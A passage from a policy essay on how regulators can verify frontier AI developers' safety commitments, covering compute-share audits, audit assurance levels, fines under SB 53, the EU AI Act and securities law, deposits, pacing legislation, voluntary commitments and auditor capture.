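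A small category is hard to measure because mislabelling even a little of a large one can greatly distort it. In one of Larsen and Dean's example disclosures, capabilities research takes 64% of computing power and all other research takes 4%. If the company labelled a tenth of its capabilities work as other research, the 4% would become more than 10%.

Large changes are much easier to confirm. In Larsen and Dean's examples, capabilities work falls from 66% of computing power to 20% when a company slows down, and an error of 6 points is small compared with a drop of 46. An audit of this kind could also have tested a pledge to give safety a fifth of all computing power, since a true share of 20% would be measured as between 14% and 26%. A regulator that wants a verifiable commitment should therefore ask a developer for a big change in how it uses its chips rather than a small increase in its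 safety share.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Audits differ in how much they rely on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that regulators and others can tell what an audit has established.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for the most capable AI |
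| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Hard-to-check commitments are mostly about what a company does, so an AAL-1 audit of one model will rarely test them. METR's work at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2. It drew on internal records and interviews, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. An audit on these terms will probably find careless mistakes and exaggeration more often than planned deception.

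A regulator can compensate for weaker audits with heavier penalties. If an audit is half as likely to catch a lie, the penalty must be twice as large to deter it.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire if any condition fails. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. That would help with developers that change type, but a company can stop caring about safety without any event an auditor would notice.

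### Penalties for false safety claims

Several laws already make some false safety claims punishable:

| Law | What it prohibits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, about how it manages that risk, or about its compliance with its own safety framework | 1 million dollars per violation |
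| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | Intentionally or negligently giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks for information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| US securities law (Rule 10b-5) | Untrue statements of material fact, and misleading omissions, in connection with buying or selling securities | For wilful violations, 25 million dollars for a company, and 5 million dollars and 20 years in prison for a person |

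SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and its penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European provision covers answers to the Commission, so it would not by itself cover a false claim in a press release. Under securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission can also seek a civil penalty as large as the violator's gain, and investors can sue for their losses.

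We can compare these amounts with the gains from release by measuring them against a developer's sales. For a developer with annual sales of 50 billion dollars, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about ten minutes of sales, and the 25 million dollars equals about four and a half hours. The maximum European fine equals about 11 days of sales for any company large enough for the percentage to apply.

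Suppose a new model would raise the developer's sales by a fifth, and a false safety claim would let it skip a 30-day delay. Leaving costs aside, the lie would gain the developer six days' worth of sales, or about 820 million dollars. The European fine would deter the lie if the chance of detection were at least 55%. Even if detection were certain, the fine under SB 53 would deter it only if the state could show more than 800 separate violations. A civil penalty equal to the gain would be enough if the developer also had to hand back the gain and the chance of detection were at least 50%.

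Securities law is therefore the strongest of the three in money terms, at least on paper, but it protects investors rather than the public. It covers a false safety claim only if the claim would matter to a reasonable investor. This is more relevant now that Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing. A company is liable to investors for material falsehoods in its registration statement, even if they were honest mistakes. American law gives listed companies some protection for statements about the future that come with proper warnings, but not in an initial public offering. After a listing, a warning that plans may change could make it much harder to hold a company liable for breaking a pledge to pause than for misstating last month's computing power.

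Larsen and Dean would use these laws for the compute disclosures they propose. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Executives could still lie, but Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive and board at risk of punishment would check the figures much more carefully. This could help substantially even if prosecutions were rare, since many errors start with staff who tell their managers what they want to hear.

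Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework. This brings a promise closer to a legal duty, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Nathan Calvin, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complains that Anthropic created a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Either way, heavier penalties for broken promises give a company a reason to promise less, so a regulator that raises the penalties should also specify what a framework has to cover.

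A deposit would ensure that the penalty is paid. Suppose a developer deposits 34 when it makes a claim and gets the money back after a year if an audit finds nothing wrong. The audit catches 30% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and tying up the money costs either type of developer 5% of the deposit. An unsafe developer expects to lose about 12, which is the full reward for the claim, so it gains nothing by lying. A safe one expects to lose about 5 and keeps 7. It would keep 8 with a fine, but a fine deters less if the developer can delay payment in court or go bankrupt first.

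### Promises that safe developers can afford to keep

Even a safe developer may break a promise if keeping it would let careless rivals overtake it. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Suppose pausing lowers a safe developer's payoff by 15 if its rivals carry on but by only 3 if they pause too, and the reward for keeping the promise is 12. The developer will keep the promise only if its rivals are also bound to pause.

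*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes binding legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

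Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions from Amodei and agrees with both: federal law should be mainly a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, and complying with it should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. Liability matters for signalling because damages can be far larger than a fine, although a company may ignore the damages if it expects to avoid an accident or to be bankrupted by one.

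Under such a law, accepting embedded evaluators would no longer be a signal, but the regulator would see inside companies that would never have volunteered. That trade-off is probably worthwhile, since the companies that most need watching have the least reason to invite evaluators in.

Developers could also tie their promises to a number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and an auditor could check it more easily than a judgment that a model has become "dangerous". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss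 has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

Binding everyone to the same rule can be wasteful when developers know more than the regulator about which models are risky. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem with a model of a race to dominate a market with AI. In the model, punishing every developer that took risks could harm society because it also held back useful innovation. The alternative was to let developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and to punish only those that broke it. This produced beneficial outcomes in all the short-race scenarios considered,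 whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

A small example shows when a voluntary scheme can do better. Suppose 20 of 60 developers have a risky model and the other 40 have a low-risk one. A safeguard costs 5 and would prevent harm worth 30 for a risky model, but only 2 for a low-risk one. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, but it can inspect any developer that doesn't promise to use the safeguard. An inspection costs a developer 1 if its model is low-risk and 8 if its model is risky, because inspectors find faults in risky models that the developer must repair.

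| Policy | Who uses the safeguard | Harm prevented | Cost to developers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required for everyone | All 60 | 680 | 300 | 380 |
| Voluntary, with a penalty for broken promises | The 20 with risky models | 600 | 140 | 460 |
| Voluntary, with no penalty | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for breaking a promise, every developer promises the safeguard but no developer provides it. With a penalty, developers with risky models prefer to promise, because the safeguard costs them less than the inspection, and the others prefer inspection. A penalty of 40 with a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to make developers keep their promises, because the expected penalty is then 5, which equals the cost of the safeguard.

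Requiring the safeguard of everyone would be better if it prevented harm worth more than 4 in each low-risk model. A blanket rule is therefore easier to justify for safeguards against dangers such as help with biological weapons, where one exempt model could do enormous damage, than for safeguards whose value varies widely between models.

### Secrets, capture and the work that auditors don't see

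The most common objection to deep audits is that they expose secrets, and Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. It is a stronger objection to publishing secrets than to showing them to auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict agreements. The company could then publish a redacted report but give the full one to its board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could judge the evaluator for itself, although the public would still have to trust the regulator.

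Another worry is capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they assess. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team at Anthropic discussed a role there, was offered a job and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends there. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

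The record so far is better than these incentives would suggest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, though METR agreed with the conclusion. But a few critical reviews can't guarantee that an evaluator will stay independent when a company threatens to end the evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If that body also chose the auditor, a company could not punish a critical auditor by choosing a friendlier one next time.

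Audits may burden small developers more, because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. An audit that cost 2 million dollars would take 10% of the sales of a start-up that earns 20 million, but 0.004% of the sales of a company that earns 50 billion. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by applying its strictest duties to large developers, but an exempt small developer that wants to prove it is safe may have no affordable way to do so. Public money for voluntary audits would help, and evaluators need not cost much. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about six person-months of work, although people with the necessary skills are scarce.

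Audits may draw effort away from safety work that nobody sees. A developer that knows evaluators will examine its monitoring system may move its best engineers onto it from other safety projects. Compute audits have the same weakness, since they reward safety research that uses many chips over research that mostly needs careful thought.

A regulator can reduce this effect by not announcing what it will examine. Suppose a developer has ten areas of internal safety work that each cost 3 a year to maintain, and the penalty for neglect is 40. If the regulator names one area in advance, an unsafe developer will maintain only that one. If the regulator picks one at random at the end of the year, neglecting any area saves 3 but adds 4 to the expected penalty, so the developer will maintain all ten. A safe developer with a fixed budget also has no reason to move money between areas. But the evaluators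 must be able to examine whichever area is picked, and at present both Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse their requests.
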